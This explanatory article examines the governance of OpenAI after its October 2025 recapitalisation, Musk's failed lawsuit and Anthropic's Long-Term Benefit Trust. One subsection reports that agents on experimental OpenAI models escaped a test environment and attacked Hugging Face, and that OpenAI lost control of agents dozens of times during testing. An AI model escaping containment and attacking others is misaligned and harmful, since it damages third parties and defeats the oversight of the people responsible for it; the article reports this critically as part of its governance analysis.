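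The overlap between the two boards is a more serious weakness. At the start, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends this as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". But it means that most of the people who can dismiss OpenAI Group's directors are also directors of OpenAI Group. The memorandum's safeguards against this are modest. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, and a second Foundation director had to be off OpenAI Group's board within a year. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must also be independent, but the board itself judges who qualifies.

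Class N protects the Foundation against investors, but offers less protection against the Foundation's own directors, who can choose to give the stock up. As a safeguard, the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to its mission, a material reduction in the rights of Class N, or the relocation of either headquarters out of California. The notice gives him time to negotiate or go to court, but not a veto. The 21 days begin only when the Foundation has supplied all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. A stock market listing is not one of the listed changes, so OpenAI could go public without triggering this requirement if it left the mission and Class N unchanged.

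Bonta agreed only not to object to the recapitalisation, and he relied on information from OpenAI. If OpenAI left out material facts, he could argue that the condition for his agreement was not met. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but ending the memorandum requires the consent of both.

### The safety rule and the committee

On "safety and security issues", OpenAI Group's certificate replaces the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation with a duty to consider only the mission. Directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". An investor who sued over billions lost to a launch delayed for safety would have little to argue, because the certificate forbids directors to weigh the loss.

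The rule's reach depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, which the memorandum doesn't define except to include everything the Safety and Security Committee does. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering lobbying, where profit and mission can also conflict. Price cuts, advertising and the size of the computing budget probably fall outside it too, though each affects how fast OpenAI has to move. The rule also doesn't require directors to be cautious. A director who sincerely believes that humanity benefits from getting powerful AI sooner can vote for a quick release and still comply.

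The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not to OpenAI Group. It reviews safety and security practices in model development and deployment. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI Group had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over its safety and security decisions. Kolter, the committee's chair, can attend all of OpenAI Group's board meetings and receives everything its directors receive. The chair may not serve on that board, but the other committee members may.

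These powers are strong on paper, and stronger than anything in the 2024 proposal. The details are harder to judge, partly because the committee's authority rests in part on a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain reviewed the terms. The group also doubted that part-time directors could supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own. The memorandum does not specify how many people the committee should have, but it obliges OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs. The Foundation's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable.

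OpenAI Group must also publish the OpenAI Charter and use its principles. These include a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The promise is much harder to enforce because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three structures.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Outcome, October 2025 |
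| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control of the business | The nonprofit managed it through a subsidiary | The new corporation's own board | OpenAI Group's board, which the Foundation appoints |
| Mission and profit | Mission came first | Directors would balance them | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance elsewhere |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special role for the nonprofit | No special role beyond its safety and appointment powers |
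| Promise to stop competing | In the Charter | Not mentioned | In the Charter, but not in the certificate |
| Attorneys general | Supervised the nonprofit, and the business through it | Would have supervised only a separate charity | Supervise the Foundation's use of its powers and can enforce the new terms |
| Nonprofit's shares | About 2%, according to 2023 reports | About $30 billion, or 9% to 19%, according to reports | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
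| Profits above the caps | All went to the nonprofit | None for the nonprofit | None, because the caps are gone |

The outcome was much better for the nonprofit than the 2024 plan, but the new structure was weaker than the old one in almost every respect except the size of the nonprofit's shareholding. Not For Private Gain identifies a possible exception in supervision by the attorneys general. They now oversee less of the business, but may supervise it more closely in practice because they have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings with OpenAI's executives.

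### What the Foundation and Microsoft received

The recapitalisation turned everyone's claims into ordinary shares, which rise and fall in value together. At a valuation of $500 billion, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth $130 billion and Microsoft's was worth about $135 billion.

New investors have since diluted both stakes. The spring 2026 round took OpenAI's valuation from $730 billion to $852 billion, which reduced the Foundation's stake from 26% to an estimated 22.3% (26% × 730 ÷ 852).

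| Owner | October 2025 stake | Value at $500 billion | Estimated stake after the round | Value at $852 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | 23.1% | $197 billion |
| Staff and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | 40.3% | $343 billion |
| Buyers in the round | None | None | 14.3% | $122 billion |

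These estimates leave out shares issued to staff since October 2025 and whatever Microsoft bought in the round, an amount that had not been disclosed when Verdict reported on the deal. They also assume all the money arrives. Until Amazon pays the conditional $35 billion of its pledge, the Foundation's share would be nearer 23%. At the $1.25 trillion price of November 2026, its stake would be worth roughly $275 billion.

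The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later at a set price. The Foundation gets shares under the warrant if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it gets more shares the higher the price is when the warrant expires. By OpenAI's description, a temporary peak before then would not count.

A tenfold rise in the share price from the $500 billion valuation would make OpenAI worth $5 trillion, but only if it issued no new shares. The spring 2026 round alone increased the number of shares by about 17%, so the same share price would now mean a valuation of around $5.8 trillion. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of 16.6% a year. By November 2026 the price was about 2.1 times its October 2025 level, which reduces the required growth to a little under 12% a year. The warrant looks more likely to pay off than it did when OpenAI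 announced it, but its value is still impossible to calculate because OpenAI did not disclose how many shares it covers.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) made OpenAI's case that the restructuring left the charity better off. The Foundation has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", he wrote, and would begin with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. Under the old terms, the nonprofit might have waited decades for money or never received any. At an event that week, OpenAI executives Jason Kwon and Joshua Achiam added that the business could now raise the capital it needed for computing power. The nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously after taking independent financial advice.

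Critics reply that the nonprofit sold its most valuable asset for too little. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion once those interests were counted. He thought a sale at fair market value would have left it with more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI answers that the stake and the warrant together make the Foundation "the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger at closing, so this claim depends on the warrant or on Microsoft selling some shares.

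Simple algebra shows what the two sides disagree about. Let C be the most that capped investors and employees could have received in total, and V the amount OpenAI eventually pays out. This leaves out the warrant, later dilution and the nonprofit's old 2%.

- Under the old terms, the nonprofit received nothing until V passed C, and V − C after that.
- Under the new terms, the Foundation receives 0.26 × V.
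- The two amounts are equal when V = C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 × C.

The Foundation gained from the restructuring if OpenAI's payouts stay below roughly 1.35 times the total of the caps, and lost if they go much higher. Outsiders can't calculate that threshold because OpenAI had not disclosed its current caps when the deal closed. The threshold would also have risen over time, since the caps were due to increase by 20% a year.

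OpenAI's best argument is that investors might have refused to put in $122 billion under a cap, and a smaller OpenAI might never have earned anything above it. But the critics' charge is hardest to answer if the future OpenAI predicts arrives. The founders designed the cap for a world in which one company builds AGI and captures an enormous share of the economy's profits. In that world the public would have received nearly everything above the caps. It would now get about a quarter or less, plus whatever the warrant adds. If OpenAI tells investors that this outcome is likely, it can't easily tell the public that their claim on those profits was worth little.

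Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant could affect the Foundation's judgement. A charity that gets a large bonus if the share price rises tenfold has a financial reason to prefer speed, which its Safety and Security Committee is supposed to ignore.

Microsoft gave up some rights and extended others. It keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has built AGI. These rights also no longer cover consumer hardware (Fortune, 2025, *At long last, OpenAI has restructured into a for-profit company*). Microsoft also lost its claim to be OpenAI's only cloud provider. This soon benefited OpenAI, because Amazon's 2026 investment came with a deal to run OpenAI's platform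 for AI agents on Amazon's cloud.

The change to the AGI terms weakened the nonprofit more than any other change. Its board used to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and the board could in theory have kept the technology off the market. The board now needs an outside panel to confirm that OpenAI has reached AGI, and Microsoft keeps its main rights either way.

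### The first year

The Foundation started slowly as a grant-maker. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that it gave $40.5 million to nonprofits in an early round and that much of its $130 billion existed only on paper. In the same article, Orson Aguilar, a leader of EyesOnOpenAI, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". In March 2026, Taylor (2026) promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it would give at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1% of the value of its stake in OpenAI. He also named five senior staff. Three had worked at OpenAI, including the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the programme on AI's risks. The Foundation was still looking for an executive director.

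In July 2026 the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. Kolter was then the only director who did not sit on both, three months before the attorneys general's deadline.

OpenAI met the deadline on 9 September, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but he is not a director of OpenAI Group. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, he has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

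Christiano's appointment is the best evidence so far that the Foundation takes its safety role seriously. Not For Private Gain had called for a new director with this kind of expertise in 2025. Even so, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an audit by critics a year after the deal, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent. The appointment clearly satisfies Delaware, which asked only for two directors who did not sit on both boards. California's memorandum, however, required "at least one current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which might mean that someone already on both boards had to leave one of them.

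The audit also lists directors' outside interests, several of which came to light through Musk's lawsuit. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. These interests don't prove that any director put private interests first, but they are relevant to the memorandum's requirement for independent directors because OpenAI Group's board decides for itself who is independent.

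#### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the escape only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored warning signs for weeks, and that it has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

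Almost nothing is public about what the Safety and Security Committee knew or did. The incident shows that the committee's best-known power, halting a release, cannot stop a model that escapes before anyone has proposed to release it. The committee's remit also covers development, so it could have required stronger containment or closer monitoring of the tests, but it would have needed to know there was a problem. The nonprofit's board struggled to supervise OpenAI in 2023 because it could not trust what Altman told it, and in July 2026, by OpenAI's own account, management itself did not know what was happening.

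According to the critics' audit, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which dealt with severe risks, shortly before the attack. It was the fourth safety-focused team disbanded in roughly two years. Another of the four was the mission alignment group, which Achiam led when he defended the recapitalisation. The critics also object that OpenAI dropped the word "safety" from its mission statement. That matters less, because the memorandum preserves the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, regardless of what OpenAI publishes elsewhere.

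OpenAI responded by disclosing more incidents and setting up a process for reporting them. It also wrote to California's governor in favour of stronger state safety rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The Foundation did not mention the attack when it announced Christiano's appointment. It said the appointment built on the October 2025 governance structure, which the attorneys general had helped to strengthen, and called him an "independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

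Bonta was not satisfied, and his office opened an investigation in September and followed it with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November 2026 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. He accuses them of misleading the public about their safeguards and of obstructing his inquiry by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted letters. CyberScoop asked OpenAI for comment, but its article, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), included no reply. The court has not yet tested the allegations.

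Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which would apply to any company, so he did not need the memorandum to sue. He claims in the complaint that OpenAI "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety." If true, this would also raise the question of whether the Foundation's directors had used their powers for the mission, which only an attorney general is well placed to ask. The obstruction claim also suggests that the regular meetings promised in the memorandum did not give his office the information it wanted.

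#### The planned listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but said it had not decided on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It has since postponed the listing to the first half of 2027.

EyesOnOpenAI wants the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI has disclosed all its governance risks. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) summarised the coalition's letter to the regulator. They say that OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public, and that the certificate does not define the "safety and security decisions" on which the Foundation can overrule everyone else. They also revealed that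 California had confirmed by July that it was investigating OpenAI, before the investigation Bonta announced in September.

The coalition points out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the whole board, because its control comes from Class N. The coalition presents this as a danger to investors, who could end up under directors chosen by a body with no money at stake. But such a sale might help the mission. It would give the Foundation cash for its charitable work and much less reason to care about the share price, although the warrant would still give it some.

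Selling its ordinary shares, however, would make it harder for the Foundation to defeat attempts by other shareholders to remove directors. If it sold them all, shareholders with two-thirds of the votes could remove three directors a year even if the Foundation objected. At its present stake, the other shareholders would need about 86% of their own votes to do this. The Foundation could keep appointing replacements who put the mission first, but it would have to keep finding people willing to take the job.

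## The lawsuit to reverse OpenAI's restructuring

Musk asked a federal court in Oakland, California, to remove Altman and Brockman, reverse OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalisation and order the payment of up to $134 billion to the OpenAI nonprofit. He lost on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late, and the court did not decide whether anyone had wronged the nonprofit. Bonta's lawsuit, by contrast, concerns OpenAI's safeguards and would not change its ownership.

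### Musk's theory and OpenAI's answer

A charity can normally spend a gift on any of its purposes. But a donor who gives money for a specific purpose can create a charitable trust, which binds the recipient to that purpose. Musk argued that his donations to OpenAI, about $38 million by the count used at trial, had created such a trust.

Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes messages from 2015 that were part of Musk's evidence. When Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman told Musk that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely.

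Musk said that Altman and Brockman breached the trust when they moved the nonprofit's intellectual property and employees into a for-profit company in exchange for equity. He also accused them of unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Musk argued that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach by investing $13 billion.

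Brockman's private journal was among the most awkward evidence against OpenAI. In November 2017 he wrote that the company could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it became a benefit corporation a few months later. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the entry in January 2026 when she allowed the case to go to trial, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

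OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk's gifts came with no terms specific enough to create a trust. It had also spent the money years before he sued. OpenAI said Musk had known about the plans and supported them, as long as he was in charge. He pushed for a for-profit company in 2017, and Tom's Hardware reports that he had registered one through his family office. He left the board in February 2018 after the founders failed to agree on who would control it.

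OpenAI also accused Musk of using the courts against a competitor. He founded xAI in 2023, and in February 2025 he led an unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI rejected. OpenAI's lawyers raised a defence called "unclean hands", under which a court can refuse to help someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. They said Musk had tried to hire away the company's staff to build a rival.

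These defences are strong against Musk but much weaker against a claim brought on the public's behalf. If a charitable trust existed, its beneficiaries were the people OpenAI was meant to help, and Musk could not waive their claims by supporting a for-profit company in 2017. His rivalry with OpenAI also has no bearing on whether the charity received a fair price. Much of the trial was about Musk's motives, but an attorney general who brought the same claim would not have faced such questions.

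### The remedies and the $134 billion

Musk changed what he was asking for three weeks before the trial. In January 2026 he had named one remedy, disgorgement, which is an order to hand over wrongful gains. The nonprofit would have had to pay more than $100 billion to Musk himself. That sat badly with his complaint that others had looted a charity. On 7 April he told the court that he wanted nothing for himself and asked it to:

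- return all wrongful gains, including Microsoft's, to the nonprofit;
- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman as officers;
- unwind the October 2025 recapitalisation;
- hold OpenAI to its original charter commitments, with the court supervising future product releases, fundraising and corporate deals.

The size of the claim came from Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan. In a court filing three days after Musk's change of plan, OpenAI (2026) set out how he had calculated the nonprofit's part of it:

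nonprofit's wrongful gains = value of the for-profit business × nonprofit's share of it × portion of that share due to Musk's contributions

The October 2025 figures illustrate the method. At a valuation of $500 billion, the nonprofit's 26% stake was worth $130 billion. Attributing half of this to Musk would give $65 billion. Wazzan then added Microsoft's gains, for a total of up to $134 billion. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, gives a higher figure for the claim.

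The $134 billion figure is about 3,500 times what Musk donated. OpenAI's first outside investors had accepted a cap of 100 times their money, and a return at that cap would have given Musk $3.8 billion. The last step of the formula is the hardest to defend, because there is no obvious way to divide a company's value between an early donor and the researchers and investors who came later. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Wazzan's analysis.

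The change of remedy created a bigger problem for Wazzan's estimate. He had testified that "all" of the OpenAI gains he calculated belonged to the nonprofit, and that he had not calculated what Altman, Brockman or any other OpenAI defendant gained. His OpenAI figure therefore measured what the charity might owe Musk, when the case was now about what others owed the charity. Only the Microsoft part still made sense as a payment to the nonprofit.

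OpenAI also objected that Musk had no right to sue on the nonprofit's behalf. Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled that he didn't in May 2025, when she dismissed claims he had brought for the nonprofit. *'Constantly Shifting': Judge Rips Musk, OpenAI As Trial Nears* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 17 April 2026 she doubted she had the authority to grant what he was now requesting. So even if Musk had won on the facts, the restructuring might not have been reversed.

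### The trial and the verdict

Musk originally made 26 claims. The judge moved the central ones ahead of the rest because of their public importance, and by the end of the trial the jury had three to consider: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and the claim against Microsoft. The judge split the trial into a first phase on liability and a second on remedies, as Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) reports. The jury was advisory, so she would make the final decision.

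The trial opened on 27 April. Jurors heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days of testimony, and some of the witnesses repeated under oath the accusations of dishonesty that led to Altman's dismissal in 2023. The jurors heard little about whether OpenAI's AI is safe, because the judge limited the trial to the alleged breach of trust.

The jury first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. OpenAI had asked the judge to end the case on this point before trial. Daily Journal reports that she refused because the two sides disagreed about what Musk had known and when.

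Each claim had its own cut-off date. Roughly, a claim was too late if Musk had known about the alleged wrong, or had good reason to suspect it, before that date. The technology site devtake lists the three dates, which match the timing of two filings. Musk filed his federal *Complaint* (2024) on 5 August 2024, and he filed the *First Amended Complaint* (2024) with xAI and the former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis on 14 November 2024.

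| Claim | Date of the complaint | Time allowed | Cut-off date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of charitable trust | 5 August 2024 | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 5 August 2024 | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | 14 November 2024 | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

Musk testified that he had believed Altman's reassurances for years and realised what had happened only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. If the jury had accepted this, all three claims would have been filed in time.

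But OpenAI had announced its capped-profit partnership in March 2019 and Microsoft's first $1 billion that July. *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* lists further admissions that OpenAI's lawyers got from Musk. He had stopped his quarterly $5 million donations in 2017 and stopped paying OpenAI's rent in 2020. Well before the cut-off dates, he had also complained that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft", which is very close to the accusation he later made in court. Musk said he had been too busy to follow events closely and had read only the first page of some documents sent to him, according to a Washington Post reporter interviewed by Bennett and Holmes.

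On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", and told the parties that a brief written ruling would follow. She also ended the second phase, which had already begun when the verdict came in.

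The Decoder (2026) reports that the jury answered only the verdict form's questions about timing. Nobody ruled on whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether Altman and Brockman breached it, and the jury didn't reach the unclean hands defense. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts", which overstates a verdict about timing. He was more careful in Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, which reports that he welcomed the result even though it left open whether his clients had stayed true to the mission.

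### The appeal

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His lawyers were preparing the appeal on 26 May, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026).

An appeal normally has to wait until the trial court has dealt with every claim, and several remain. Musk still has antitrust claims, and OpenAI has counterclaims accusing him of harassment and of making a "sham bid" for the nonprofit's assets (Daily Journal, *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment*, 2025). None of these claims would return control or assets to the charity. Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, said he expected to ask for permission to appeal before they are resolved.

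The appeal looks difficult. What Musk knew and when is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact. His best argument may concern the unusual use of an advisory jury. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), the law professor Shari Diamond says an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The Ninth Circuit would therefore review the judge's own findings, which federal rules require her to state even when an advisory jury agrees with her. If it thought they lacked enough detail, it could send the case back for fuller ones. To reverse the recapitalisation, Musk would still have to win on timing, then on the merits, and then persuade a judge who doubts she can grant his remedies.

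### Who can still sue

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim. The law gives very few people standing to sue over how a charity is run, partly so that charities don't spend their money fighting everyone who dislikes their management. The usual view is that enforcing a charitable trust is the state's job. Musk's case might have settled whether a donor to a nonprofit AI lab can also enforce one, but the verdict did not answer that question.

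| Who | What they could enforce | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | The charity's purpose, its directors' duties and the October 2025 terms | They reviewed the recapitalisation and let it close |
| A director of the OpenAI Foundation | The proper use of charitable assets; removal of another director | Nine of the eleven also sit on OpenAI Group's board |
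| A donor who attached conditions to a gift | Those conditions | Proving them, and suing in time |
| OpenAI Group shareholders with 2% of the stock, or $2 million of it after a listing | The duty to balance profit with the mission and other interests | They have no claim over the charity's assets |

The attorneys general are in by far the best position to challenge the restructuring. They don't have to show that OpenAI harmed them personally, and they can demand documents. Bonta declined to join Musk's suit, and because he agreed not to object to the recapitalisation, it would be awkward for him to attack the whole deal. He could much more easily enforce the terms he negotiated.

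In its filing against Musk, who left the board in 2018, OpenAI noted that California law lets a single director of a charity ask a court to remove another. Kolter and Christiano, who sit on the charity's board but not on OpenAI Group's, could in principle bring a case that Musk could not, though they would be suing colleagues over a structure they joined and help to run.

Donors have a narrower right to sue. Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code allows a suit by someone with a contractual or property interest in assets held in charitable trust, such as a donor whose agreement says the money must be returned if the charity misuses it. General messages about governance are a much weaker basis for a suit. The same section lets the attorney general authorise a private person to sue in the public's name. This would have solved Musk's standing problem if Bonta had been willing to do it.

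Shareholders are the least likely to help the charity, because they gained when the profit caps disappeared and would lose if a court restored the caps.

### Why reversal gets harder

If the three-year limit that applied to Musk's trust claim also applied to a challenge to the recapitalisation, a donor who knew about the deal when it closed would have until 28 October 2028 to sue. The same limit expired long ago for the 2019 changes, which matters because Musk's own nonprofit expert, David Schizer, testified that his concern was with "earlier" restructurings, not the 2025 deal.

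California's attorney general has much longer, since section 12596 of the state's Government Code gives him ten years to recover charitable property. That period would run to October 2035 for the recapitalisation and to March 2029 for the creation of the capped-profit company. In practice he has less time, because a court can refuse to reverse a deal if doing so would be unfair to people who relied on it, and the number of those people grows every year.

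In April 2026, less than six months after the recapitalisation closed, OpenAI was already arguing that reversal would "unsettle the expectations of numerous parties" who had arranged their affairs around the new structure. Investors who have bought shares since the closing had nothing to do with the decisions Musk complained about, and a listing in 2027 would add many more such investors. Trust law generally protects a buyer who pays a fair price without knowing of a breach, and a court would struggle to identify everyone who had traded the shares on an exchange.

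OpenAI's complaint about Musk's timing is partly fair. He learned the outline of the final deal in September 2025 but did not try to stop it, and he asked the court to unwind it only more than five months after it closed. However, he had asked the same judge in November 2024 to block an earlier version, and she refused. A private challenger can easily sue too early, while the terms are still changing, or too late, after investors have paid. The attorneys general avoided this problem because they could negotiate before the deal closed.

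A court could still help the charity without reversing the restructuring. It could order people who profited from a breach to pay the Foundation or transfer some of their own shares to it, and later investors would keep what they bought. Such an order would require evidence of how much each person gained at the charity's expense and a plaintiff entitled to collect that amount on the charity's behalf, both of which Musk's case lacked.

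## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock market listing

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can press OpenAI about its mission because a charity controls it, but no charity has ever controlled Anthropic. Anthropic's seven co-founders, all former OpenAI employees, set it up in 2021 as a public benefit corporation (PBC) that could sell shares from the start. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who have no financial stake in Anthropic and have the right to choose a growing share of its directors.

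### Why Anthropic added a trust

The public cannot make a PBC's directors weigh the public's interests against profit. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Companies also often pay directors in shares. Directors therefore have strong reasons to put stockholders first, even though they are free to consider the public.

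Anthropic thought this mattered more for AI than for most products because of externalities, which are costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. People harmed by an AI system without ever dealing with its maker can't bargain over terms as customers and suppliers can. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be unusually large and thought that laws did not yet address them adequately. It therefore wanted most of its directors to answer to somebody besides investors.

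Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday business. The trust was for rare decisions with very high stakes, such as whether to test a new model thoroughly for catastrophic risks when a rival might launch first.

The idea for the trust goes back to Anthropic's first investment documents in 2021, which provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would start electing directors in 2023. The company's stated public benefit has also changed since then. Willison (2026) quotes the original charter, in which the company promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

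### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

In a typical trust, trustees manage property for named people, called beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Delaware also allows purpose trusts, which have a stated aim instead of beneficiaries. Anthropic chose this form and gave the trust the same purpose as the company.

Someone must be able to enforce a purpose trust, and Delaware law lets the trust's founding document specify who. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design Anthropic's trust as the company's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

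AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked AI companies' safety practices, raised concerns about this right in an early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. According to a comment under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the critique's writer was later told that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the trust's rules.

That sounds right, but it leaves nobody with a good reason to complain if the trustees do too little. Members of the public can't sue them. The trust is not a charity, so no attorney general supervises it the way Bonta and Jennings supervise the OpenAI Foundation.

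Unlike the Foundation's directors, who must serve a charitable mission, Anthropic's trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company "responsibly balances" profit with the other interests a PBC must consider. A trustee who ignored investors completely would break the trust's terms, and investors with a large enough stake could then take the matter to court.

### The 2023 design

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them. Sitting trustees elect new ones, and must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments but do not need their approval.

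The trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which Anthropic created at the end of a funding round in 2023. The same round gave investors a board seat. Class T initially carried the right to elect one of five directors, rising to two and then three. The last increase was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024, under the fundraising condition. Anthropic said that a gradual handover would let it correct mistakes in an experimental structure, and that young companies often work best when few people share control.

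Class T also entitles the trust to advance notice of some major actions. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, based on a copy of the charter obtained from Delaware, found that the trust must receive five days' notice before a transfer of shares carrying at least half of the total vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), whose pseudonymous author read the September 2026 version of the charter, reports that Anthropic must also notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model.

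Notice gives the trustees a chance to object, but they would have to act through the board, by persuading directors or replacing the ones they elected, and five days is very little time to find a new director. Under the terms outsiders have seen, the trust can block important decisions only if its directors cooperate, though Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to block them.

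### Trustees and directors up to October 2026

Nine people have served as trustees.

| Trustee | Main position when appointed | Time on the trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
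| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity in the effective altruism movement | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former California Supreme Court justice | January to August 2026 |
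| Ben Bernanke | Fellow at the Brookings Institution; former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Chris Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Since October 2026 |

By these dates, the trust has not had five members since December 2023. For more than a year after Christiano left it had three.

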